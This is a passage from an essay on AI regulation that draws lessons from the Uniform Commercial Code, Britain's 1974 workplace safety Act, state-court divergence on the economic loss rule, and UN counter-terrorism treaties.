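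Another push came from Congress. *Downtown Code* (Kamp, 2001), a history based on the drafters' letters and minutes, traces the whole project to a federal sales bill of the late 1930s, which New York merchants supported. Llewellyn wanted Congress to enact the new law because he expected the states to follow. The drafts included provisions for a federal version until spring 1951. That year Robert Braucher, another drafter, argued that no state should adopt the Code without reasonable assurance that Congress soon would.

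Congress never enacted the Code as national law, and persuading the states one by one was slow. In 1942 Llewellyn predicted that the Code would be finished by 1946, but the sponsors didn't offer it to the states until 1951. Pennsylvania enacted it in 1953. In Indiana it got caught in a quarrel between two factions of the Republican Party. In Massachusetts a committee chairman insisted on being personally convinced of practically every provision. New York's banks strongly opposed the Code, in some cases calling it "communist inspired".

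In February 1953 Governor Dewey referred the Code to the New York Law Revision Commission, which spent three years and almost a third of a million dollars on it. Other states waited to see what New York would do. In October 1954 the commission's director, John MacDonald, spoke in confidence to Walter Malcolm, a lawyer who had redrafted the Code's article on banks. MacDonald said the commission doubted that the sponsors should have taken on every subject at once, and believed that about a quarter of the sections still needed changes. But he said the commission did not want to kill the Code, because it would then face "twenty years" of work to achieve much of the same result.

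The sponsors revised the text in 1956, and in 1957 Massachusetts became the second state to enact it. According to the Uniform Law Commission, every other state followed within about twenty years of Pennsylvania's enactment, although Louisiana has never adopted the article on sales. Widespread adoption therefore took more than thirty years from the start of drafting, and nearly eighty from the first uniform act.

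The Code has also needed constant upkeep. A permanent editorial board has maintained it since 1961, with an endowment that publishing royalties help replenish. Every state adopted the thorough revision of Article 9 completed in 1998, and federal rules have displaced large parts of the article on banks. A country that codified its AI law would also have to keep updating it.

### What the drafters gave away

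The draft of May 1949 protected borrowers as well as lenders. It required lenders to disclose the terms of consumer credit and to give notice before repossessing goods from a consumer who had already paid more than 60 per cent of the debt. Kamp found that business representatives wanted the unified security interest but objected to almost any restriction on how lenders could use it. He notes that they saw consumer protection as paternalism but did not see lenders' new powers as a shift of power.

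At a drafting meeting early in 1951, Mentschikoff asked Francis Ireton, who chaired the American Bar Association's division of mercantile law, whether his group would support the Code if the disclosure rules were removed. Ireton thought he could persuade it to. Mentschikoff believed that women's groups and labour unions could be roused to defend the rules, but Ireton had already approached a union without success. William Schnader, one of the Code's main promoters, said that if they waited for such groups, they would never get the Code passed in any state.

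Gilmore wrote that year that lenders were being offered a much better law of secured lending in exchange for accepting consumer protections. By 1956 lenders had the better law, and the drafters had removed the last of the protections. Congress later required similar disclosures in the Truth in Lending Act. The official comment that the Hawaii State Legislature reprints gives a principled reason for the omission, that consumer credit raises special problems unsuited to a general commercial code, but Kamp's minutes show a compromise made to win votes.

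The drafters also gave way on dangerous products. Early versions of the sales article let injured people sue a manufacturer directly for breach of warranty. A lawyer for Bethlehem Steel objected that this would mean "150 million people that can sue us". After the food and drug industry objected too, the drafters narrowed the right to members of the buyer's family and household, and later to guests as well. Courts then developed strict liability for defective products, outside the Code. Kamp thinks this was the worst possible outcome for the manufacturers, who could have lobbied legislatures over a provision in the Code but had much less influence on judges.

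Kamp's account fits a more general argument about privately drafted codes. Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *The political economy of private legislatures*, modelled the commission and the institute as legislatures. In their model, such bodies tend to reject major reforms. A single dominant interest group usually gets precise rules, because these leave judges little room to undo its gains. If strong groups oppose each other, they block each other's proposals, and the result is vague standards or nothing.

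Schwartz and Scott contrast the open-ended rules of the original sales article with the precise rules in later revisions of the articles on cheques, bank collections and secured lending, where banks and other lenders had more influence. Schwartz adds in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures* (2002) that their model correctly predicted precise rules in the revised Article 9. The long deadlock over revising the sales article, which Scott sees as a fight between evenly matched interests, ended in a text that no state enacted. A related project on software contracts became a separate act, UCITA, which had little more success.

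Other commercial lawyers doubt the model. Mooney's reply to Scott, *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, summarises objections from Peter Alces and David Frisch. They argue that experts may favour a revision simply because they want better law, that ordinary members do study and debate the drafts, and that a public legislature would be no better informed. In *On the U.C.C. Revision Process*, Frisch and Alces (1996) compare the U.C.C. with the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress enacted, instead of assuming that a public legislature does better.

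Schwartz and Scott describe their own evidence as mostly anecdote and impression. They treat the original sales article as one that the dominant interests had largely ignored, but Kamp's archive shows that manufacturers got its warranty provisions rewritten. This weakens their example, though it supports their broader point that organised interests shape these codes. The link between the number of interest groups and the precision of the rules is much less certain.

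Both sides can accept that private drafting works best on technical subjects where people agree about the goal. Even on those subjects, some of the people affected may have no part in the drafting. Rasmussen, in *The Uneasy Case Against the Uniform Commercial Code* (2002), defends the Code on the whole but, by Schwartz's account, criticises the revised Article 9 for overlooking people injured by a business. If one of the shop's refrigerators burns down a customer's kitchen and the shop then fails, the bank still takes its $6,000 first. The customer had no reason to follow the drafting of Article 9, because he was not a creditor before the fire.

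### How far AI safety resembles a shop loan

Secured lending is an unusually good subject to codify late. Lenders keep making the same few kinds of loan, so courts see the same mistakes many times. The losses are in money, and lenders can allow for them in the interest they charge. When the bank lost $3,600 over a label, the other creditors gained $3,600. The confusion also led to legal fees and prevented some loans, but a country could put up with that for fifty years.

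The parties also wanted much the same thing from the law. An excerpt from the Cato Institute's *Privatizing Commercial Law* argues that rules for dealings between corporations should promote efficient markets, and that fairness between the two companies is irrelevant. That may be acceptable for a bank and a finance company, but it doesn't help decide how much risk an AI developer may impose on people who never agreed to deal with it. An AI accident could kill people or disable a power grid, whereas a commercial dispute may only move money from one creditor to another. For the worst accidents, there may also be no long series of cases to learn from.

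Some AI rules do resemble the law before Article 9, especially those that make a developer describe one model differently to each regulator. Mistakes in that paperwork are frequent but usually cheap to correct, so lawmakers could reasonably wait to see which formats work. The companies that bear the cost would have good reason to press for a single system, as American lenders eventually did.

Duties to prevent serious harm are less suited to waiting for a code. In the 1950s the Code needed lenders' support to pass, and lenders used that leverage to get its protections for borrowers removed. AI developers would have similar leverage over a late code, because the legislature would need them to cooperate or at least not object. If safety duties were already in force when the bargaining began, developers would have to persuade the legislature to repeal them, whereas the lenders in 1951 only had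 to ask the drafters to leave a section out.

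## How did Britain replace industry-by-industry safety laws with general duties?

Britain regulated safety at work industry by industry for about 170 years before it passed a general law, so its experience is the closest precedent for a sector-first plan in a field where mistakes kill people. British employers had less bargaining power than the American lenders of 1951, because detailed safety duties already bound many of them when talks on a general law began. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 kept those duties in force until new regulations replaced them, and required the replacements to maintain or improve the old standards.

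### A statute for each evil

Parliament passed the first factory Act in 1802 to protect pauper children who worked as apprentices in cotton mills. It relied on local magistrates to appoint visitors to enforce it. Many magistrates had little interest in factories or were close to the mill owners, so the Act achieved little. In 1833 Parliament gave the job to four government inspectors with a right to enter any mill. An 1844 Act required mill owners to fence machinery because it was catching women's clothing and injuring them. By then Parliament had begun a separate series of statutes for mines, and in 1875 it passed another Act for explosives. Farm workers had almost no protection until 1952, and most shop and office workers waited until 1963.

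The economist Sidney Webb wrote in 1910 that "each successive statute aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil". Parliament consolidated factory law in 1878, 1901 and 1961, but detailed rules kept multiplying, and none of these Acts covered mines or farms.

In 1967 the Ministry of Labour proposed merging factory law with the law on shops and offices. The plan came to nothing because, as Sirrs explains in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, it left out premises that other departments regulated, such as mines, and so would have kept most of the old boundaries. After two years of consultation the minister, Barbara Castle, decided that an independent inquiry would give the government more leverage to break with the old system. In May 1970 she appointed a committee of seven under Lord Robens, a former union official and Labour minister who ran the nationalised coal industry.

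### What the Robens Committee found

The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work*, came out in July 1972. *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018) reproduces it. The committee counted nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 subordinate instruments containing the detailed rules. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared the work of administering these laws with local authorities.

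Nobody had planned the boundaries between the safety laws. Factory inspectors visited railway signal boxes, while local authorities inspected shops on railway premises. Parts of the Royal Opera House counted as factories or shops, and other parts came under no safety statute. A factory inspector who visited Dudgeons Wharf about the demolition of some empty oil tanks could not tell whether the Factories Act or the construction regulations applied. He referred the question to his superior, and it was still unresolved two weeks later when there was an explosion. The committee complained that officials had to work out which law applied before they could ask who knew most about such tanks, though it did not blame the explosion on the confusion over the law.

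The rules also went out of date faster than departments could replace them. New regulations under the Factories Act took an average of five years from first draft to final text, and one set took fifteen. Regulations on making felt hats (1902) and cutting files by hand (1903) were still in force. A working party of several departments had been discussing controls on dangerous substances since 1968 without reaching a conclusion.

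Much of the law responded to disasters. The committee cited the controls on new medicines that followed the thalidomide tragedy, and fire rules shaped by the deaths of eight people at Eastwood Mills in Keighley. It also cited Aberfan, a Welsh mining village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in October 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren. Mining law required frequent recorded inspections underground but did not require them for waste heaps on the surface. Sirrs adds that the colliery manager did not have to report any of the casualties, because the reporting duty covered only mine employees, none of whom was hurt. Parliament passed a statute on waste heaps in 1969.

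Robens was a controversial choice because of how he had handled Aberfan as head of the Coal Board. *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022) quotes the academic Iain McLean, who called the appointment "beyond satire".

The Robens Report complained of "too much law of the wrong type". Most of the rules dealt with physical conditions such as machine guards and lighting, but about four-fifths of reported factory accidents came from causes such as falls, lifting and hand tools. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and found clear breaches of regulations behind only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents. The committee concluded that adding more detailed rules would do little good. It also believed that having so many rules encouraged people to leave safety to inspectors.

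### The people the statutes missed

The Department of Employment estimated that, despite these laws, about five million people worked in places that no workplace safety statute covered. They included staff in schools, hospitals, airports and road haulage depots. Sirrs cites a later official figure of eight million, almost a third of the workforce, in *Accidents and Apathy*.

Hospital staff handled dangerous substances, and theatre staff worked with complex machinery. Both groups fell outside the statutes mainly because most of the statutes applied only to listed kinds of premises, and nobody had added hospitals or theatres.

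After Britain had added sectors one at a time for 170 years, at least a fifth of workers were still unprotected. This is strong evidence against expecting sector-by-sector laws to eventually cover everyone. It is much harder to say how many injuries wider coverage would have prevented, because employers generally had no duty to report these workers' accidents to the main safety inspectorates.

### Duties that follow the risk

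Unions and employers both wanted reform, and Ashton reports that their national bodies wrote jointly to the government to ask for early legislation. Parliament passed the Act in July 1974, two years after the report. Its main duties are short:

| Section | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | employers | protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work |
| 3 | employers and the self-employed | run the business without exposing other people to risks |
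| 4 | people who control premises where others' employees work | keep the premises and equipment safe |
| 5 (since repealed) | people who control certain premises | prevent harmful emissions into the air |
| 6 | designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers | make sure that articles and substances for use at work are safe |

For example, under the old law, the duty to guard a theatre's scenery winch might depend on whether that part of the building counted as a factory. Under the Act, the theatre company must protect its stagehands (section 2) as well as the audience and any freelance riggers (section 3). If another company controls the building, that company has duties under section 4, and the winch's manufacturer has duties under section 6.

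The duties overlap on purpose, because the committee thought a worker would be safer if several people were responsible for the same danger. Overlapping duties also mean that drafters don't have to choose a single "operator" to hold responsible. The hospital, the software contractor and the worker on shift could each have a duty that matches what they control. Section 6 is the nearest equivalent to a model-level duty, because the manufacturer must make the winch safe for use at work whichever industry buys it.

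Most of these duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Court of Appeal had held that this means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer can omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a guard for the winch would last ten years and remove a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of a death. If we value a life at £2 million, the guard prevents an expected loss of £200 a year, or £2,000 over its life. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a guard that costs £3,000. The Act would probably require it, since £3,000 isn't grossly more than £2,000, but it would not require a guard that costs £100,000. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

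When a precaution becomes cheaper, more employers have to take it, so the standard rises without any amendment to the Act. The same would be true of tests for AI systems. But someone has to estimate the risk first, which is hard for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

The Act made the general duties part of criminal law, so inspectors could enforce them. Some lawyers had told the committee that the duties would merely repeat the common law, under which injured workers could already sue, but inspectors could not enforce the common law. The Act also let inspectors issue improvement notices, which order an employer to put something right by a set date, and prohibition notices, which stop a dangerous activity. *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022), a review by former officials of the new regulator, reports that inspectors had previously needed a court order and obtained only a handful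 a year, whereas the number of notices grew into the thousands.

This addresses much of the worry that the meaning of broad duties becomes clear only after somebody has been hurt. An inspector who sees an unguarded winch can act that day. The remedy works less well for dangers an inspector can't see, which may include a model's dangerous capabilities.

### One regulator, and a slow clearance of old law

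The Act created a Health and Safety Commission to propose regulations, with members from employers' groups, unions and local authorities. A separate Health and Safety Executive (HSE) employed the inspectors, and the two bodies merged in 2009. HSE took over the inspectorates for factories, mines, nuclear installations and air pollution in 1975. The agriculture ministry objected to losing its inspectors and did not hand them over until 1977.

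The Commission could also approve codes of practice, which describe ways of meeting a duty. An employer need not follow a code, but a court can treat a failure to do so as evidence of a breach unless the employer shows that it met the duty another way. Robens had wanted such codes to replace many regulations, but Myers found that in practice they mostly supported regulations. In 2011 *Reclaiming health*, a government-commissioned review, called for HSE to review all the codes because some were out of date or too long.

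In 1974 Parliament left the old statutes in force but gave ministers the power to replace them step by step through regulations. Robens had recommended a determined effort to clear out the old rules, but the Commission chose to start with the dangers that seemed most pressing. Its regulations on lead (1980), asbestos (1987), hazardous substances in general (1988) and noise (1989) each applied in every industry.

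Removing the old law took much longer. The mining industry resisted new rules until shortly before it had almost disappeared. From the mid-1980s, European directives determined much of the programme, and they were often more detailed than Robens had wanted. A government review in 1992–93 still found the law "too voluminous, complicated and fragmented".

Britain had general duties for almost everyone at work within a year of passing the Act, but it was still replacing the older rules two decades later. If Parliament had insisted on replacing them all first, hospital staff would have waited until at least the 1990s for protection. This supports passing a general AI duty early, even if lawmakers expect a full code to take a long time.

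### How much safer did work become?

Deaths at work fell substantially. HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* (2025) gives 495 for 1981 and 223 for 2004/05, and its *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 126. Robens had put the number at about 1,000 a year around 1970. But his total included road transport workers, and HSE's figures leave out most road deaths, so the drop between 1970 and 1981 is weak evidence about the Act's early years.

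Work had also been getting safer for decades before the Act. The Robens Report gives the annual death rate in factories as 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century and 4.5 in the 1960s. In *Accidents and Apathy*, Sirrs gives the same numbers per 10,000, which must be a slip. The Factories Act covered more than eight million people, so a rate of 4.5 per 10,000 would mean at least 3,600 deaths a year among them.

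Deaths fell by about 2.2 per cent a year in the earlier period and have fallen by about 3 per cent a year since 1981. At the old rate, there would have been about 180 deaths in 2025/26 instead of 126. On this rough comparison, the old trend alone would account for about 85 per cent of the fall since 1981.

The comparison isn't exact, because it uses a death rate for factories and a count of deaths for all kinds of work. The workforce has grown since 1981, so the later record is somewhat better than it looks. Robens also suspected that progress had stalled in the 1960s. If he was right, the old trend may have ended by 1974, and the Act deserves more of the credit.

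But Britain also lost many of its most dangerous jobs. In the year to March 1968, accidents in the Coal Board's mines killed 133 people, more than died in all of British industry in 2025/26. Closing a mine ends the deaths there regardless of the law, so the decline of coal and other heavy industry could explain much of the difference between 180 and 126.

International comparisons don't settle the matter either. HSE reports that Britain is among the safest of a wide range of countries. But Britain already had the lowest manufacturing death rate of the eight countries that the Robens Committee listed for the 1960s. Countries counted deaths differently, but the Act clearly doesn't explain all of Britain's good position.

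Accident figures also leave out most deaths from disease. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in 2024, about seventeen times the number of workers killed in accidents in 2025/26. It usually takes decades to develop, so many of those who died were exposed under the old statutes or in the Act's early years. Harm that builds up while a legislature waits may not appear in the statistics until long after the legislature has acted.

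The best test would be to compare injuries in schools and hospitals before and after 1975, but nobody can do this properly because there are no reliable records from before then. The Act's clearest achievement was extending protection to millions of people. It probably saved lives, but we can't tell from the national figures how many.

### Was apathy the problem?

Robens thought apathy was the most important single cause of accidents, and he wanted employers and workers to take more responsibility for safety themselves. This "Robens philosophy" has had critics from the start. In Hansard (1973), one MP said that anyone with a fortnight's experience in a steelworks could have told the committee about apathy "in 10 minutes". Sirrs summarises the academic criticism. Patrick Kinnersly thought it a dangerous myth that employers and workers share an interest in preventing accidents. Robert Baldwin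 called the committee's view of enforcement almost "starry-eyed". Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that self-regulation breaks down if one of the partners, such as an underfunded HSE, stops doing its part.

Evidence from before the Act supports the critics. The government had spent years urging firms to set up safety committees, yet the number in the largest firms fell between 1956 and 1964. In 1966 the government threatened to make committees compulsory, and by 1969 the total had risen from 5,826 to 9,847. Detailed rules could also work well. After new regulations on power presses in 1965, accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The Robens Report itself calls this strong evidence that regulations can be effective.

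The Robens committee may not have considered these arguments fairly. Sirrs found from the committee's papers that it adopted many of the Factory Inspectorate's beliefs without question and quickly dismissed the unions' call for more inspectors. It had largely settled its main conclusions by January 1971, seven months after its first meeting.

Defenders reply that the committee did not simply blame careless workers. Ashton points to its statement that "employers must first look to their own attitudes". Myers notes that the 1992–93 review found very widespread support for the Act's framework, although it criticised the detailed law. But in *Work and Health*, a review of a book on fifty years of British regulation, Brodie (2025) endorses the book's account of "stark deficiencies" in the current system.

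Much of this dispute is about enforcement, and a legislature can adopt general duties without trusting companies to regulate themselves. Parliament went further than Robens by letting unions appoint safety representatives, a right that took effect in 1977. AI developers, like the employers of the 1960s, know more about their own operations than any inspector does. The history of safety committees suggests that developers will more readily use that knowledge to improve safety if they expect to be held accountable for doing so.

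Britain soon supplemented its general duties with stronger controls for the worst hazards. In June 1974, as Parliament was completing the Act, a chemical plant at Flixborough exploded and killed 28 people. Robens had already recommended a special unit for such hazards. HSE set one up, and an expert committee published three reports between 1976 and 1984. Those reports led to rules requiring operators of the most dangerous sites to identify themselves to HSE and send it safety reports to assess.

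### The industry that stayed outside

Offshore oil had its own safety statute from 1971. Robens listed it among several statutes that should join the unified system, perhaps at a second stage, unless there were very sound reasons to leave them out. The general duties applied to offshore platforms from 1977, but the Department of Energy kept its own safety inspectors and enforced the law there.

On 6 July 1988 leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, and the explosion and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that the department's inspections had been too superficial to test how well the platform managed safety. He recommended that HSE take over, which it did in 1991, and that operators submit a "safety case" for each installation, a document that shows how they control its major hazards.

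By then HSE had several years' experience of assessing similar reports from chemical plants on land. An oil and gas platform has a lot in common with a chemical plant, but even after Flixborough the offshore regulator had not required these reports. Nobody can show that HSE would have prevented the disaster, but the case is a reason to doubt that knowledge gained in one sector reaches the regulators of another. Robens had seen little regular collaboration between the old inspectorates, and keeping a separate offshore regulator preserved that weakness.

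Railways followed a similar course. Their inspectorate stayed in the Department of Transport until 1990, when it moved to HSE after an inquiry into the 1988 train crash at Clapham Junction. Each of these industries came under HSE only after a disaster, much as many of the old statutes had been passed only after disasters.

Some subjects have since left HSE. Myers records that air pollution moved to a new environmental inspectorate in 1987, and that rail safety later went to the railways' economic regulator. Nuclear safety got its own agency within HSE in 2011, which became independent in 2014. Parliament repealed section 5 of the 1974 Act, and separate environmental statutes now govern air pollution. But the rail and nuclear regulators still enforce the Act's general duties alongside their own specialised rules. A country could likewise keep its medical and financial regulators for AI and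 have them enforce the same basic duties.

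## Do scattered rules grow alike when nobody consolidates them?

The American commercial code and the British safety Act both had drafters who set out to unify the law. A sector-first plan would need much less from a legislature if scattered rules became similar on their own. American state courts offer a good test, because they often answer the same question with nobody coordinating them. Another test is the United Nations treaties against terrorism, which governments have written one subject at a time since 1963. For thirty years, governments have failed to agree on a general treaty.

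### Why judge-made law might improve

In 1921 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another", so that the law they make together is better than any one judge's work. Economists later suggested how this might happen. Richard Posner argued in 1973 that judges tend to choose efficient rules. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest argued that the law can become more efficient even if judges don't aim for that, because inefficient rules lead to costly disputes, which people are more likely to take to court. Judges therefore get more chances to replace inefficient rules than efficient ones.

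In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) asked whether the law would still improve if judges were biased. Their example is a dog that bites someone while off its lead. They score how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place is, each from 0 to 1, and assume that the owner should pay if the two scores add up to at least 1. The owner of a gentle dog (0.3) should therefore pay for a bite on a playground (0.9) but not for one in a forest (0.1).

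The first appeal concerns only the dog's temper, so the first judge bases the rule on that alone. Suppose owners must pay if the dog's temper scores at least 0.5. If all combinations of scores are equally common, this rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. A later judge must respect the rule but can "distinguish" a new case using a fact the first judge did not consider, such as how crowded the place was. An unbiased judge who does this halves the errors, to 12.5 per cent.

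Even biased judges usually make the rule more accurate, because they add a relevant fact to it. Gennaioli and Shleifer prove that if judges can easily change the law, their changes improve it on average, however biased they are. Some disagreement among judges helps, since judges who all think alike have less reason to reopen an old rule. But the law becomes fully efficient only if every judge is unbiased, changing the law is easy, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful to society.

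Even then, better rules need not be more alike. Suppose two states both start with the 0.5 rule. In one, the next judge minds wrongly charging an owner three times as much as wrongly turning away a victim. In the other, the next judge has the opposite bias. The model's formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Owner of a dog below 0.5 pays if the place scores at least | Owner of a dog at 0.5 or above pays if the place scores at least | Wrong decisions |
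|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule in both states | never pays | always pays | 25% |
| New rule, judge who favours owners | 0.875 | 0.375 | 16% |
| New rule, judge who favours victims | 0.625 | 0.125 | 16% |

Both states now make fewer mistakes, but they disagree in a quarter of cases, whereas before they agreed in all of them. The model follows a single line of precedent and includes nothing that would make two separate lines converge. The hospital and lending regulators who each refine their own definition of "operator" are in the same position as the two states.

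### 461 construction disputes

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested the theory on real decisions. Shleifer had helped build the theory through his work on the dog-bite model, and Posner, a federal judge by 2010, through his 1973 argument about efficiency.

They studied the economic loss rule, which limits claims in tort, the law of wrongful harm. Suppose a builder installs windows badly and rain gets in. If the rain ruins the owner's sofa, the owner can sue the builder in tort. If the only loss is the cost of refitting the windows, the rule bars a tort claim, and the owner has only the remedies the contract provides. The reasoning is that people who can negotiate a contract should deal with such risks in it. California's Supreme Court gave the rule its modern form in a 1965 case about a truck with defective brakes, and courts began applying it to construction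 in the 1970s.

Construction changed little over the period and works much the same way across the United States, so a rule that suits Utah should also suit Colorado. If the states' rules stayed different, local needs would be a poor explanation.

Niblett and colleagues searched a legal database for state appeals in which the rule came up. After removing irrelevant cases and separating appeals that involved several disputes, they had 461 disputes from 1970 to 2005. They read each opinion and recorded the state, date, parties, any written contract and the court's main reason for any exception it made.

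They then divided the exceptions into two groups. Most states accept the "generally recognized" ones, such as fraud or damage to other property. Courts elsewhere reject the "idiosyncratic" ones. For example, Colorado's courts hold that builders owe property owners a duty in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah do not. For each idiosyncratic case, there was a factually similar one in which a court had applied the rule.

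Courts applied the rule without exception in 63 per cent of the disputes. They made a generally recognized exception in 25 per cent and an idiosyncratic one in 12 per cent.

If the law was converging, the idiosyncratic exceptions should have disappeared. They became rarer for about 25 years, falling to roughly a tenth of cases by the mid-1990s, but then became more common again. Exceptions of all kinds followed a similar U-shaped path. Niblett and colleagues say they would have reported convergence if they had written the paper ten years earlier.

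The later rise depends on few cases, since there were only 57 idiosyncratic exceptions in the whole period. The upward trend after 1995 is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. It is slightly stronger if we add the 61 cases in which a court accepted such an exception in principle but found it did not fit the facts. The data are therefore better evidence that the law did not settle than that it was becoming less uniform.

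The states also differed a lot from one another. Among the five with the most cases, New York's courts made exceptions in 16 per cent of disputes and California's in 53 per cent. California's rate was falling, while the rates in New York, Illinois and Florida were rising. Region, economic growth, how states choose judges and the judges' politics did not explain the pattern.

### What moved the courts

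Some of the change came from plaintiffs. As the rule became established, fewer of them alleged negligence and more alleged fraud or misrepresentation, which the rule was less likely to bar. This helps explain the increase in generally recognized exceptions. It doesn't explain the idiosyncratic ones, because courts were adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected.

Sympathy may also have influenced the courts. They made idiosyncratic exceptions in 17.6 per cent of disputes where a weaker party, such as a homeowner, sued a stronger one, such as a manufacturer, compared with 7.4 per cent where both sides were strong. But the rate was also 17.6 per cent when a strong party sued a weak one, although there were only 34 such disputes. Courts were also more willing to make these exceptions when there was no written contract between the two sides.

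The US Supreme Court had little lasting influence on state courts. In 1986 it strongly endorsed the economic loss rule in *East River*, a shipping case that did not bind state courts on construction. State courts that cited the case rejected the claim 76 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent in later decisions that did not cite it. But judges may have cited it to support a conclusion they had already reached, and they cited it less often after the early 1990s.

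Experience helped reduce idiosyncratic exceptions. States with more cases made fewer of them, and a state's first ten decisions contained more than its later ones. This is encouraging for a sector-first plan, but experience did not eliminate them. From 1997 onwards, about three-quarters of the idiosyncratic exceptions came from states with at least ten cases in the data.

A study of one rule can't show how often rules fail to converge. The economic loss rule lies on the disputed border between contract and tort, and Niblett and colleagues expect less controversial rules to converge faster. The courts also agreed on a great deal, since in about 88 per cent of disputes they either applied the rule or made an exception that most states accept.

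The coding may also have missed good reasons that judges had for the idiosyncratic exceptions. But at least one judge dissented in 19 per cent of the cases with such exceptions, compared with 9 per cent of those with generally recognized ones. If the idiosyncratic exceptions simply fitted unusual facts, we would not expect dissents to be so much more common.

A legislature that saw its sectoral AI rules converging might take this as a reason to keep waiting. The construction cases were also converging in 1995, but the trend reversed soon afterward.

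### A clause that spread from treaty to treaty

Treaty drafters can start from a common text, which the state courts mostly did not do. The first UN-era treaty in the series, signed in Tokyo in 1963, dealt with offences on board aircraft. Hijacking then became much more common. The Commonwealth counts 67 hijackings between 1930 and 1967, 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. In December 1970 a conference at The Hague adopted a treaty on the seizure of aircraft.

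Under Article 7 of the Hague treaty, if a hijacker flees to another country, that country must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever", even though the crime happened elsewhere. The prosecutors treat the case like any other serious offence, so they may still decide that the evidence is too weak for a trial.

The International Law Commission (2014), a body of experts that helps the UN develop international law, found a duty to extradite or prosecute in every sectoral treaty against terrorism since 1970. These include treaties on diplomats (1973), hostages (1979), ships (1988), bombings (1997), financing (1999) and nuclear terrorism (2005). Drafters of treaties on torture and corruption also modeled their wording on the 1970 Hague Convention against aircraft hijacking.

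Several other clauses usually came with it. Each country must:

- make the offence a crime in its own law
- give its courts jurisdiction over a suspect who is on its territory and whom it does not extradite
- take steps to keep the suspect in custody and make a preliminary inquiry
- treat the offence as one for which it can extradite people.

Perera (2013) points out in *The obligation to extradite or prosecute* that the jurisdiction clause can apply even to a country whose only link to the crime is that the suspect is there.

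The drafters knew what they were borrowing from other treaties. In a record of the International Law Commission's work on the treaty protecting diplomats, the commission's chairman compared a proposed article with the Hague treaty and two others. None of the three had a similar provision, so he explained why the working group that submitted the article wanted to add it.

The 2014 report found that many treaties had changed the Hague wording when they copied it, sometimes in ways that affected the duty itself. The commission decided it would be "futile" to try to harmonize all the clauses. Even when rules start from one text, a later codifier may have many versions to reconcile.

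The clause was easy to reuse because it works for any crime. According to a commentary from AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states, the early treaties listed specific offences. Drafters could write a new list and attach the same procedures without defining terrorism.

A list has the disadvantage of covering only the acts its drafters included. Aviation alone has needed six instruments: the Tokyo and Hague treaties, a 1971 treaty on sabotage, a 1988 protocol on airports, and another treaty and protocol in 2010. British safety law grew in much the same way, with Parliament passing a new statute for each danger it noticed.

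### Thirty years without a definition

In December 1996 the UN General Assembly set up a committee on terrorism and, in effect, gave it a sector-first plan. According to a transcript published by Human Rights Voices, the committee was to write a treaty on bombings first, then another to supplement the existing treaties, and then address a comprehensive legal framework. The sectoral work went well, producing treaties on bombings, financing and nuclear terrorism within nine years.

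India proposed a comprehensive convention in 1996, but the committee ended its work in 2013 without finishing the draft. The Assembly's legal committee has repeatedly taken it up again since then.

A general treaty on terrorism has to define terrorism and specify whose actions count. Governments disagree about both, especially about people who fight a foreign occupation. IANS's *India calls for early adoption of international pact against terrorism* (2026) reports that some countries have blocked the proposed convention because they think it should not cover "freedom fighters", an exception that India rejects. The article calls the distinction "invidious", but IANS is an Indian news agency reporting on a dispute that involves the Indian government.

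Governments also disagree about actions by states. The draft would exempt armed forces during an armed conflict because the laws of war already govern them. Members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of 57 states, have wanted the exemption to cover all parties to a conflict, including during foreign occupation, which could protect some fighters who don't belong to a state's army. In July 2026 Ukraine accused Russia of a "campaign of terror", and Russia replied that Ukraine was the one attacking civilians. A general definition would have to include or exclude attacks by states on civilians.

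More experience is unlikely to produce an agreed definition, because each government can already see which of its friends and enemies a definition would cover. But a government that joins the hijacking treaty cannot know whether it will later be holding a suspect or requesting one, so it has reason to want an extradition clause that works for both sides. This is probably part of why procedures spread while the definition did not.

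Governments have accepted broad wording in a treaty with a narrow purpose, and a country can join a sectoral treaty like this while still disputing what terrorism means. The 1999 treaty on financing terrorism covers money for any act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. According to a United Nations transcript, Iran's delegate told the General Assembly in July 2026 that Iran had joined the treaty in October 2025. In the same speech, he called attacks on Iran's nuclear sites "tantamount to an act of nuclear terrorism".

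On 1 July 2026 the General Assembly voted 140 to 3 for a text that, among other things, called on states to make every effort to conclude the convention. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* reports that the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it. The United States called the text "bloated" and Israel called it outdated, so the vote did not measure support for the convention. Voting in favour did not commit a state to a particular definition. In the same debate, Mexico complained of "legal vagueness and fragmentation".

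The legal committee debated terrorism again from 5 to 7 October 2026. The Assembly had already recommended another working group "with a view to finalizing" the draft, according to the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*. The 2023 working group had the same task. An Indian delegate again asked for early adoption, thirty years after India's proposal.

### What can be copied and what has to be chosen

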